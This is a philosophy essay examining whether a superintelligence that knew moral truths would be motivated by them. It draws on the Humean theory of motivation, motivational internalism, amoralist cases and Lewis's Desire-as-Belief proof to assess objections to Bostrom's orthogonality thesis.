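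Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended the Humean theory by appeal to direction of fit. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit. Such a state is a desire, so there is a desire behind every action. A belief can't take its place, because a belief has to fit the world.

If the Humean theory is true, the motivating belief objection fails, as Danaher says in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*. The machine's belief that killing is wrong, like its belief about the melting point of steel, would affect what it did only if it already had a relevant desire, such as a desire not to do wrong. A machine that wants only paperclips has no such desire. Danaher thinks Bostrom was wise not to rest his case on the theory, since it may be false.

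Smith's argument also leaves room for beliefs that motivate by producing desires, since it shows at most that a desire is present whenever somebody acts. Thomas Nagel defended a view of this sort in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Some desires, such as hunger, come over people, but others result from reasoning. A woman who learns that she will be living in Rome next year may come to want to learn Italian because she sees that she will have a reason to speak it. Nagel would agree that she has this desire when she signs up for lessons, but he would say that her recognition of the reason produced the desire and explains her action. He also thinks that people can recognise reasons in other people's interests without already caring about those people.

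If Nagel's view were true of every agent, it would give the objection its second link. A paperclip maximiser that recognised a reason to spare the people in the town would acquire a desire to spare them, so its action would have a desire behind it, as Smith requires. To prevent this, a Humean has to add a claim about where desires come from. The philosopher Sinhababu adds that reasoning can lead to a new desire only if a desire is among its premises. On this version of the theory, the maximiser may reason from wanting paperclips to wanting steel, and then to wanting an iron mine, but it can't reason its way to a desire not to kill from the belief that killing is wrong alone. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith in *Mind*, argues that Smith's paper neither brings out the central issue between the two sides nor settles it.

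Humeans and their opponents both offer examples, and each side can usually explain the other's in its own terms. Humeans point out that two people can both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief while only one of them gives. Their opponents answer that the person who didn't give may have felt some inclination to do so and a stronger one to keep the money. Russ Shafer-Landau, who rejects the Humean theory, describes a woman who mistakenly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds the work dull and drops out after a summer as a carpenter. He argues that she never had the desire, so the belief must have motivated her to enrol. A Humean can reply that she enrolled because of a different desire, such as wanting to please her parents.

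*Humean Moral Motivation* (2013) gives an evolutionary argument for the Humean theory. Other primates sometimes help one another, and desires and means-end beliefs explain this well. Since humans share ancestors with them, we should prefer an account of human moral motivation that also builds on desires and means-end beliefs, without supposing a special mechanism for acting on moral beliefs when the ordinary one could produce the same behaviour. This is a sensible way to guess how human minds work, but it provides little evidence about machines, which have no primate ancestors and could have mechanisms that evolution never produced.

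The difference between human beings and other possible minds is a bigger problem for the objector than for Bostrom. According to the Humean theory, belief alone can't motivate any mind, but Bostrom needs only one possible superintelligence that wants nothing but paperclips and isn't motivated by its moral beliefs. Nagel may be right that people pass from belief to desire, but they may do so because of some feature of human minds that a machine could lack. An objector therefore has to do more than refute the Humean theory, and show that some beliefs motivate every mind capable of having them. Shafer-Landau, for instance, thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but that they may fail to do so in someone who is exhausted, seriously depressed or overwhelmed by a contrary impulse.

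### Seeing what the situation requires

John McDowell's view comes closer to the idea that some beliefs would motivate anyone who holds them. Imagine two people at a party who both notice that a guest is standing alone and looking miserable. One goes over to talk to him and the other doesn't. A Humean would say that they have the same belief and different desires. McDowell would say that a kind person sees the situation as one that calls for her to go over, and that anyone who felt no pull to do so would not see it the same way. On this view, a person who isn't moved has failed to understand the situation as the kind person does. McDowell claims only that a virtuous person's way of understanding a situation guarantees motivation, not that every moral belief does. That way of understanding depends on a wider understanding of how to live.

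Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, observe that this seems to require a "besire", a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Humeans have objected that no such state could exist, because it would have two opposite directions of fit and so would have to both give way to contrary evidence and survive it. Margaret Little answers that the two directions can concern different propositions. The machine's besire might be a belief that the people in the town ought to live and a desire that they live. Seeing that they were dying would give the machine no evidence against the belief that they ought to live, and the desire could survive it too.

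Little's answer shows that besires are not contradictory. The objector also needs to show that no superintelligence could have the belief without the desire, which is much harder. Someone who believes in besires can say that a machine with only the belief would not really share the virtuous person's view of the situation. That may be true, but the machine could still know a great deal about the town, including what virtuous people think about it, and lack the motivating state.

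Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, thinks that some moral states do have both directions of fit, but that they are not beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. So how things appear to a person can differ from what she believes. Similarly, a committed utilitarian may believe that a doctor should secretly kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five, even though the killing still strikes him as wrong. Kauppinen calls such moral appearances intuitions and argues that they motivate because they consist of emotions like anger and guilt. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it because, according to Kauppinen, it doesn't seem right to him.

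Kauppinen accepts internalism about intuitions but not about ordinary moral beliefs, which he thinks motivate some people and may leave others unmoved. If he is right, whether a machine had a motive to spare the town would depend on whether it had something like moral emotions. A machine convinced by argument that killing is wrong might have only a moral belief, which might not motivate it.

### Wrongness, reasons and agony

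Danaher's 2014 version of the objection doesn't say which true beliefs motivate. The belief that an act is wrong is the obvious candidate, and philosophers have discussed it most. But many people who ask "Why be moral?" seem to know what morality requires. Someone might even believe that it would be right to keep a promise without believing she has any reason to keep it.

It is harder to imagine someone being indifferent to a belief about what she has most reason to do. If a woman concludes that, all things considered, she has most reason to leave a burning building, but feels no inclination to leave, she seems irrational by her own standards. But a paperclip maximiser may never have most reason to spare people. According to Bernard Williams, an agent has a reason to do something only if its existing motivations could lead it to do so. If he is right, a superintelligent maximiser whose motivations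 all concern paperclips has no reason to spare anyone for their own sake, and if its beliefs are accurate, it won't think it has one. An objector who relies on this belief must therefore argue that some reasons apply to every agent, whatever it wants, and moral realism alone doesn't guarantee that such reasons exist.

The belief that one is now in agony may be more closely connected with motivation than any other belief. A man who puts his hand on a hot stove wants the pain to stop, but he would pull his hand away before forming any belief about it, so it may be the pain that motivates him. Beliefs about other people's agony don't motivate everyone to stop it. A torturer, for example, carries on because he knows his victim is in agony. A machine that felt nothing could never correctly believe that it was in agony. A machine that did feel agony would have a motive to protect itself, but that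 wouldn't help the people in the town. To be motivated to help them, it would also need to believe that agony is bad no matter who feels it, and that belief raises the same questions as the belief that killing is wrong.

### Grades of internalism

Internalists agree that moral judgement is necessarily connected to motivation, but they disagree about how strong the connection is. To compare their views, let *J* be the claim that the paperclip maximiser sincerely judges it wrong to kill these people, and *M* the claim that it has at least some motive not to kill them.

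Unconditional internalists, whose view Dung calls strong internalism, hold that, necessarily, if *J* then *M*, whatever else is true of the machine. On this view, a machine that makes the judgement has a motive to spare the people, so the second link holds. But the motive may be very weak, and the machine may still kill everyone in the town, with slight reluctance.

Most internalists today accept something weaker, partly because depressed or exhausted people seem to make moral judgements that don't motivate them at all. Conditional internalists hold that, necessarily, if *J* and the judge meets some further condition *C*, then *M*. Björklund and colleagues describe several proposals for *C*. Some philosophers say that the judge must be psychologically normal. If this means normal for a human being, a paperclip maximiser doesn't meet the condition. If it means normal for the judge's own kind,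 a maximiser that has only ever been motivated by the prospect of more paperclips is functioning normally, and an internalist would have to explain why its normal functioning should include acting on moral judgements. Others, following McDowell, say that the judge must be morally perceptive, and a machine that had learned what is wrong from books or by calculation might not be.

The most promising condition for an objector is that the judge must be practically rational, because a superintelligence sounds like a very rational agent. Smith defended a view of this kind in *The Moral Problem*, arguing that to judge an act right is to judge that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who judges this and still has no desire to do it is irrational, because her desires don't fit her view of what she would want if she were rational.

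The maximiser could be irrational in this sense and still be very good at making paperclips. Smith's condition requires an agent's desires to match its judgements about what a fully rational version of itself would want, whereas Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires only skill in pursuing the desires it has. The neuroscientist and philosopher Adina Roskies makes the related complaint that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, it is trivial that practically rational people want to do so. The objector needs a non-trivial condition that every very good planner meets.

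Smith has continued to look for a deeper connection between rationality and morality. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) says "the holy grail of moral philosophy" is an argument showing that anyone who could respond rationally to her situation, and used that ability, would choose to be moral. If such an argument worked for every possible agent, and if planning well required the same ability, it would strongly support the view that a superintelligence would be moral. But in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says his earlier account of how reason can criticise a person's intrinsic desires (roughly, desires for things for their own sake) was wrong. He now looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

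Many internalists also say that moral motivation is defeasible. This can mean that a stronger desire may outweigh the motive, in which case *M* is still true. It can also mean that something, such as depression, may stop the motive from arising at all, in which case *M* is false although *J* is true. The second possibility damages the objection more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plausible account of moral motivation has to allow for someone whose "more indelible motivational makeup" impedes or defeats the force of moral facts. A machine that can care only about paperclips fits this description.

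Those whom Björklund and colleagues call deferred internalists propose a still looser connection. They hold that if *J*, then either *M* or some suitably connected moral judgement comes with motivation. On one version, the connected judgements are those of the judge's community. A machine that learned the word "wrong" from human beings might then make a real moral judgement without being motivated itself, because the same judgement motivates the people it learned from. This kind of internalism therefore allows a superintelligence to hold true moral beliefs without being moved by them.

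Only the unconditional grade secures the second link, unless someone finds a condition that every superintelligence must meet. The objection as a whole also needs the machine's new motive to override its other motives. J. L. Mackie found a view this strong in Plato. In the *Republic*, philosophers who come to know the Form of the Good can safely rule with unchecked power, because this knowledge makes them pursue the good and overcomes every contrary inclination. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, and that values so strange do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers on both sides of the dispute reject the idea that moral judgement brings an overriding motive.

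### The amoralist

The main argument against unconditional internalism appeals to the amoralist, someone who seems to make sincere moral judgements but isn't motivated by them at all. One example is a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and the poor. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to go on, but she still judges that she ought to. She isn't depressed, and she seems to mean the same thing by "ought" as she always did. If such a person is possible, it seems that a machine could make the same sort of judgement and be equally unmotivated by it.

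Internalists have examples too. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, imagines that you persuade an undecided friend, just before the polls close, that he morally ought to vote. He agrees, says he is glad to have settled the matter, and announces he is going to bed. When you ask about voting, he answers that he knows he ought to vote but doesn't see why that should motivate him at all. Most people would be baffled, and might doubt that he had really accepted the conclusion.

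Smith adds that people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. If someone who protests outside abortion clinics becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, her friends will expect her to stop protesting. An externalist has to explain this by a further desire, and Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do whatever is right. He objects that good people care directly about the welfare of those they love, and that caring only about doing the right thing would be a kind of "fetish". Externalists reply that a person can care about both. David Brink suggests that the link between moral judgement and motive may depend on sympathy, which is widespread among humans but not necessary. Even if Smith is right, he explains how good and strong-willed people behave, and a paperclip maximiser may have neither sympathy nor any wish to be good.

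Internalists have several ways of explaining the amoralist. R. M. Hare said some people use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense. A criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was wrong, meaning only that it was what other people call wrong. Smith says amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail because they haven't mastered moral concepts. He compares them to a person blind from birth who has a reliable way of applying colour words. Such a person might call every ripe tomato red, but many would doubt that she has the same concept of red as people who can see.

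Bromwich defends unconditional internalism by arguing that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it. She borrows the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a man who speaks good English and can pick out sofas as well as anyone. He has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if people sat on them. He identifies sofas correctly but misunderstands what a sofa is. In the same way, an amoralist may identify every wrong act correctly and still not understand the judgement that those acts are wrong.

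Albert's case shows that being able to classify things is not always enough for understanding. It doesn't show that motivation is what the amoralist lacks, since Albert's mistake is an ordinary false belief about furniture. Bromwich admits that amoralists don't need to have an odd theory of morality. She is only trying to deprive externalists of an argument, and she succeeds to the extent that the argument relies on the amoralist's skill with words.

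The two sides have reached something of a stalemate over these cases. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found that the intuitions of people without training in philosophy give surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that the whole dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "belief". Believing something in the thin sense is, roughly, just representing it as true, while believing it in the thick sense also involves some emotional or practical commitment to it. The retired charity worker may still believe in the thin sense that she ought to go on, but no longer in the thick sense. Researchers have also looked for real amoralists among psychopaths and people with brain injuries, but an internalist can question whether these people make moral judgements at all.

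### Dung's argument

Dung takes an argument from earlier work by Häggström. It combines moral realism, internalism and the view that people can know moral truths. If there are moral truths that can be known, a superintelligence would know them. If anyone who judges an act to be wrong necessarily has a motive not to do it, the superintelligence would have a motive to act morally.

The premises are fairly popular. Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to Dung, about 65% of the specialists in metaethics, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% favoured anti-realism. Only 41% of them favoured internalism, against 45% for externalism. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered the question about motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 39% externalism, according to PhilPapers'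 *Moral motivation*. The question didn't distinguish grades of internalism, so many who chose internalism may accept only a conditional version.

These figures don't show how many people hold both views. If the two were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would be both realists and internalists (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung cautions that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Realists lean towards externalism because of an old argument in metaethics. If moral judgements necessarily motivate, and beliefs alone never do (the Humean theory), then moral judgements are not beliefs but perhaps something more like desires. Realists want them to be beliefs, so that they can be true, and many therefore give up internalism. An objector who keeps both realism and internalism has to reject the Humean theory or answer the argument some other way,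 as Smith tried to do. If moral judgements were more like desires, they would motivate, but there would be no moral truths in the realist's sense for a machine to discover.

Dung points out that a superintelligence might not satisfy the condition in a conditional version of internalism, and that something might defeat its moral motivation. He then makes his task harder by assuming that unconditional internalism is true. He argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how moral knowledge will affect an agent.

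He uses the amoralist to explain this. An internalist can admit that a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers, give her friends good moral advice and feel no motivation to act morally. The internalist only denies that she genuinely judges that she ought to do the things she recommends. Perhaps she uses the word "ought" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or lacks the concept. In any case, Dung says, her judgements don't count because they don't play the right part in motivating her, not because of how intelligent she is.

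The same applies to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Unconditional internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that it did not make a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

Björklund and colleagues use an analogy from Jon Tresan to show how a necessary connection can be so harmless. Necessarily, every planet orbits a star, but only because people don't call a thing a planet unless it orbits one. If a passing star threw the Earth out of the solar system, the Earth would no longer be a planet in this sense, but its rocks and oceans would still exist. Tresan thinks that "moral judgement" may work in the same way, and that an ordinary belief counts as a moral judgement only if motivation accompanies it. If so, the machine could lose its motivation and still know everything it knew about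 the town, though its beliefs would no longer count as moral judgements.

Not every internalist accepts that model. McDowell and other believers in besires think that moral judgements motivate by their nature. On their view, the unmoved machine lacks a state of mind, not just the label "moral judgement". Dung's conclusion still holds. If a certain state of mind would motivate the machine, and the machine isn't motivated, then it isn't in that state. The objector still has to show that every superintelligence would be in that state.

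### Whether the machine lacks a truth it ought to have

A realist can reply that Dung has only replaced a problem about the machine's motivation with one about its knowledge. If killing *is* wrong and the machine doesn't genuinely judge that it is, then the machine doesn't know a moral truth. A superintelligence is supposed to know more than any human, and many humans know that killing people for paperclips is wrong. So the unmoved machine would be ignorant about something important and would not be a superintelligence.

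This reply has some force against Dung's claim that the amoralist's failure is independent of intelligence. Lacking a concept sounds like an intellectual failing, and Bromwich's Albert would understand sofas better if he reasoned better about them. The reply also fits Bostrom's 2003 definition, which says that a superintelligence excels in general wisdom, among other things. A realist might well say that an agent isn't wise if it fails to see that people matter more than paperclips.

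But the orthogonality thesis concerns skill at prediction and planning, and the missing judgement doesn't seem to matter for that. The machine may already know which acts are wrong, in the sense that it can sort them as reliably as the best human judges. It may also know why people call them wrong and what they will do to prevent them, and be able to construct every argument a good moral philosopher would give. Making the judgement in the internalist's full sense would give it a motive to spare the town. Albert's error, by contrast, does affect planning, since someone who thinks sofas collapse under people will make bad decisions about where to seat his guests.

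The realist can still say that the machine ought to know the truth about killing. The realist may be right, and if some reasons apply to every agent, the machine may be failing to respond to the most important ones. But saying this criticises the machine, just as one might criticise a brilliant fraudster for having no conscience. It doesn't show that such a machine can't exist.

The realist's reply also makes the first two links harder to defend together. If a machine can believe that killing is wrong just by representing it as true, it is easier to suppose that a superintelligence would come to believe it, but there is little reason to think that every mind with the belief would be motivated by it. If a state must motivate to count as the belief, the second link is secure, but the first becomes the claim that every superintelligence acquires a state that includes a motive to spare people.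 Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will deny that claim, so the objector needs an independent argument for it.

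## Lewis's proof about desire and belief in goodness

The philosopher David Lewis tried to settle part of the dispute about motivating beliefs with a mathematical proof. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), he argued that no agent could satisfy a precise version of the view that beliefs about what is good bring desires with them while also learning from evidence in the standard rational way. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, notes that most of Lewis's critics have accepted the proof and tried to show that an opponent of Hume can accept it too. Others reject one of its assumptions.

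### Degrees of belief and desire

Lewis reads Hume as saying that belief is "the slave of desire", and restates this in terms of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. The theory represents an agent's beliefs by credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks rain is 70% likely. If A is a claim such as "the town survives", P(A) is the agent's credence in A, and V(A) is a number measuring how desirable the agent finds the prospect of A being true.

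Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(A) is, roughly, how good the agent expects things to be if A is true. The agent divides the ways in which A could be true into cases S₁, S₂ and so on, and averages their desirability, weighting each case by its probability given A:

V(A) = V(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + V(A and S₂) × P(S₂ given A) + …

In *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, Russell and Hawthorne (2015) give an example with two boxes. Someone tosses a coin and puts $100 in a red box if it lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. A blue box contains $80. One of the boxes is yours. If you care only about money, the red box is worth $100 × ½ + $0 × ½ = $50 to you, so you should hope for the blue one, even if the coin landed heads.

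The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. The agent drops every possibility that the new information rules out and scales up its credences in the others in proportion, so that they again add up to 1. For example, someone who learns that a die has landed on an even number raises her credence in each of 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3.

### The proof

Lewis's target, which he calls Desire-as-Belief, is the thesis that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as it believes the thing to be good. He writes Å ("A-halo") for the claim that A is good, so the thesis is

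V(A) = P(Å).

A machine that is 80% confident that the town's survival would be good therefore desires it to degree 0.8. In this simple version, a thing is either good or not, and V ranges from 0 to 1, as credences do.

The proof also assumes Invariance, which says that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Let P′ and V′ be the agent's credences and desirabilities after it has learned A. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, set out the simplest form of the proof, which begins with a chain of equalities:

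P(Å) = V(A) = V′(A) = P′(Å) = P(Å given A).

Under Desire-as-Belief, V(A) equals P(Å) before the agent learns A, and V′(A) equals P′(Å) afterwards. By Invariance, V(A) equals V′(A), so P(Å) equals P′(Å). By conditionalization, P′(Å) equals P(Å|A). A and Å are therefore independent, so learning that the town survives must leave the machine exactly as confident as before that the town's survival is good. But a rational agent can't keep A and Å independent as it learns other things.

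Suppose the machine has a credence of 1/2 in A and 1/2 in Å, and the two are independent. A reliable informant then tells it "A or Å", meaning that the town survives, or its survival would be good, or both. This rules out one of the four possibilities, and the machine divides its credence among the other three.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The town survives, and its survival is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
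| The town survives, and its survival is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town dies, and its survival would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town dies, and its survival would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The machine's credence in Å is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Its credence in Å given A is still (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2. A and Å are no longer independent, so Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can no longer both hold.

The information "A or Å" rules out only a case in which the town dies, so it doesn't change how good the machine expects things to be if the town survives. Russell and Hawthorne build their own version of the proof on this fact. The machine's desire for the town's survival stays at 1/2, because it depends only on the cases in which the town survives, while its belief that survival would be good rises to 2/3. The gap is much larger if the machine starts with a credence of 0.01 in each of A and Å. The same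 information then raises its credence in Å to about 0.5 and leaves the desire at 0.01. So, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*, it doesn't help to say that desire only roughly matches belief, or is only proportional to it.

A machine could avoid the problem by being certain of "A or Å" from the start, since it would then learn nothing from the informant. But it would have to be certain that the town will survive if its survival isn't good. Russell and Hawthorne call the claim that whatever is not good must be the case the "Pessimistic Conclusion". Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up Desire-as-Belief than conditionalization.

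Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that the proof is conclusive, because it assumes that an agent could learn any claim and nothing more. Perhaps nobody could learn only "A or Å". Having a trusted informant tell the machine "A or Å" seems to come close, but the machine would also learn that the informant had said it.

### How likely and how good

The simple thesis also fails to distinguish how likely a thing is to be good from how good it would be, and this defect doesn't depend on Lewis's proof. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller contrasts being sure that his phone works only half the time with thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly.

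Stefánsson and Bradley turn this into a counterexample. Two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat and may drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so according to the simple thesis you desire it to a degree close to 1. You find saving both about twice as desirable. The thesis then requires a credence of nearly 2 that saving both would be good, but a credence can't exceed 1. To avoid this, you would have to be less than half confident that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, your confidence that saving any one of them would be good could be no higher than one in six.

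Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational agent desires things to the degree that it expects good from them. If Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree *i*, his thesis is that V(A) is the sum, over all the degrees, of

*i* × P(Gᵢ given A).

For example, a machine might think that if the town survives, there is a 90% chance that the world will be good to degree 10 and a 10% chance that it will be good to degree 2. It then desires the town's survival to degree 9.2. This avoids the problem with "A or Å", because both the desire and the expected goodness depend only on cases where the town survives.

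Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept desire as expectation. They disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think this must ultimately depend on people's desires. If a machine's own desires set its standard of goodness, a paperclip maximiser satisfies Broome's thesis, since the good it expects is paperclips. An objector to the orthogonality thesis needs the anti-Humean reading, on which the agent's beliefs about value settle how good each outcome is. Broome's formula allows that reading but gives no reason to prefer it. Williams adds that the formula connects desire only with beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, though one would expect an agent to be motivated also by the belief that it is good to give this money to charity.

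### Whether Invariance is true

Stefánsson and Bradley's main objection to Lewis's proof is that Invariance contradicts the decision theory he used. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. A certainty, such as that it will either rain or not rain, is no news, so its desirability stays fixed, usually at zero. As an agent becomes more confident of A, the news of A becomes less exciting, and V(A) approaches that same fixed value. Someone who is almost sure of surviving the day won't be thrilled to hear that she will, though she would be devastated to hear that she won't.

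In the example of the two boxes, if each box is equally likely to be yours, you expect $65 on average, so the news that you have the blue one is worth $15 to you. Once you have learned it, the same news is worth nothing. But the amount you expect to have if the blue box is yours is $80 both before and after. Invariance therefore holds for the expected amount but not for the value of the news, and the disagreement is largely about which of these V should measure. If V measures the expected amount, as it does in Williams's presentation, the proof still works against the simple thesis. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that one could interpret Jeffrey's formula this way, but they think it is not the standard interpretation.

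Lewis argued for Invariance by considering possibilities so detailed that each one includes a full account of what is good. An agent can value such a possibility without consulting its own opinions about goodness and "just follow the built-in hypothesis". For example, Lewis says that if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer for ever, that would be good, though he gives the case almost no credence. Stefánsson and Bradley object that a possibility this detailed has to include a claim about its own goodness. One can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting claims that refer to themselves.

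Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that an agent can satisfy both Desire-as-Belief and Invariance if it treats facts and values as independent. They represent each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities of the two to get the probability of the world. Facts and values then stay independent as long as the agent learns only facts. "A or Å" mixes facts and values, so it isn't purely factual information. Bradley and List add that there is little reason to insist on Invariance when facts and values are correlated.

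Their construction is consistent, but the agent it describes could never learn about value from facts. Watching people suffer, or hearing what wise people approve of, would not change its credences about what is good. An objector who hopes a superintelligence would discover moral truths as it learned about the world can't want it to reason this way.

The case of Ann and Bob refutes the simple thesis even without Invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley keep a version of Broome's thesis, and a version of Desire-as-Belief with many degrees of goodness, by allowing the content of claims about goodness to change. In their version, the worlds that count as good to degree 10 are those the agent currently values to degree 10, and this set of worlds can change whenever the agent learns something. They point out that Humeans can accept this. A paperclip maximiser can accept it too, and the best worlds for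 it are the ones with the most paperclips.

### A "good" that depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit respond similarly while accepting Lewis's proof. Desire-as-Belief assumes that each A has a single claim Å, the same for every agent at every time. They suggest that "good" may instead be indexical, like "here", so its meaning depends on who uses it and on that person's state of mind. On one such view, "it is good that the town survives" means "I approve of the town's survival". The content of Å can then change when the machine learns "A or Å", and the machine may give the new claim a credence of 1/2 rather than 2/3, in which case belief and desire still match.

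Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, there is some claim that the agent happens to believe to the same degree, but that match is no reason to call it the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory". The reply does succeed for anti-Humeans who only want some necessary connection between belief and desire, but it gives little support to the motivating belief objection, because a paperclip maximiser that calls paperclips good, and means that it approves of them, has a true belief that matches its desire exactly.

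If "good" works like this, it is also hard to see how people can disagree about what is good. When a person says that the town's survival is good and a machine says that it isn't, both may be correctly reporting their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit reply that speakers may assume that their minds work alike, so that a difference in attitude is a sign that someone has gone wrong. That assumption may be reasonable among human beings, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, it doesn't hold for intelligent minds in general.

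Hájek and Pettit's account of "right" is more useful to an objector. On one view they discuss, the right act is the one that leads to the most good as far as the agent can tell, and what is good is the same for everyone. "Right" then varies only with the agent's estimates of what will happen, so it could never come to mean "productive of paperclips". An objector would still have to show that every mind wants to do what it believes is right in this sense, and Hájek and Pettit don't argue for that.

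### Causal decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result, but argue that an anti-Humean may escape it by adopting causal decision theory. Suppose you don't know whether your heart is healthy. Learning that you are going to take heart medicine would be bad news, since people who take it usually have heart trouble. On Jeffrey's formula, this lowers the value of taking the medicine, whereas on causal decision theory the value depends only on what the medicine would do. On the causal theory, learning that A is true can change how much you value A. If you found out that you had taken the medicine, you would think it more likely that you needed it, and so value having taken it more. Invariance then fails, so Lewis's proof no longer works as he stated it.

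Williams argues that this offers "no shortcut". The causal theory differs from Jeffrey's formula only when an agent is uncertain which actions would cause which results. For an agent certain of the relevant causal facts, the two give the same answers, so the proof works again. Desire-as-Belief is supposed to hold for every rational agent, so it has to hold for this one too.

One formulation of the causal theory does escape. On this formulation, an act's value depends on what would be true if the agent did it, and Williams thinks following it leads to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you one sweet if you refuse to play, or two if you toss a fair coin many times, but you go to hell if every toss lands heads. Some philosophers hold that it is simply true that so many tosses wouldn't all land heads. If they are right, hell has no weight on this formulation, and you should play.

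Byrne and Hájek suggest other ways to resist the proof. Decision theory may lack the means to express what anti-Humeans believe, or the proof may apply only to "hyper-idealised rational agents". The second suggestion would reassure someone concerned with human motivation, but it is less helpful for claims about superintelligences, which would presumably come closer to the ideal.

### Desire by Necessity

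Lewis was much gentler with another anti-Humean view. According to Campbell, the philosopher Huw Price had proposed replacing P(Å) with P(Å given A) in the equation, which protects it from the proof. Lewis replied that Price's thesis was really a different one in disguise, which he called Desire by Necessity:

V(A) = P(G given A).

G is the claim that something objectively good happens. Lewis described this as a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of anti-Humeanism and didn't try to refute it, but thought it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism.

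According to Desire by Necessity, every rational agent desires G, whatever it believes. Its beliefs affect only which acts it thinks will make G more likely. The view therefore differs from the motivating belief objection, in which the motive comes from a belief. Desire by Necessity is compatible with the Humean theory, since every rational agent would already have the desire.

This would threaten the orthogonality thesis even if there were no motivating beliefs. Suppose that G is the claim that people flourish. A rational machine would then value paperclips only to the extent that they made it more likely that people would flourish, and it would not turn anyone into paperclips just to have more of them. If every superintelligence had to be rational in this sense, none could have paperclips as its final goal. Bostrom's reply that beliefs can't motivate by themselves would not answer this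 argument.

The threat is smaller if G is only the proposition that something good happens, which leaves open what is good. A machine could then desire the good, believe wrongly that paperclips are the only good thing, and behave just like a paperclip maximiser until it changed its mind. Its final goal would differ from a paperclip maximiser's, but people would be safe from it only if it also found out what is good.

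Campbell distinguishes two claims that the equation might express. The first is that there is a single G by which every rational agent values things. The second is that every rational agent values things by some G, which may differ between agents. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the second claim. One agent's G might be that people flourish and another's that there are many paperclips, and both could follow Jeffrey's formula and conditionalize without error. Only the first claim excludes the paperclip maximiser, and decision theory doesn't support that claim, because its rules restrict how an agent's desires fit together but not what the agent desires.

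Lewis may also have been too quick to call the view unproblematic. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) equates the view with Broome's desire as expectation and proves that it can hold alongside three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

### Rational requirements and possible minds

The objection's second link is only that a certain belief brings some motive to act, so it doesn't depend on the exact match between belief and desire that Lewis attacked. Russell and Hawthorne extend his result to a looser principle they call Good News, which is that when you learn that A is good, you should value A more than the way you already expect things to be. They show that if this principle has no exceptions, it implies that what is good can't be true. Their proof relies on agents who are already certain of A, for whom A can't be better than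 what they already expect. A defender could reply that the principle was only meant for cases where the agent is still unsure whether A is true.

Piller suspects that Lewis's proof contains an error, because it would refute far too much. According to almost every theory of rationality, people should do what they believe to be best, and the theories differ only over what "best" means. Decision theory itself defines the best act as the one with the highest expected utility. But if Lewis is right, even the belief that an act is best in this sense can't rationally require anyone to want to do it.

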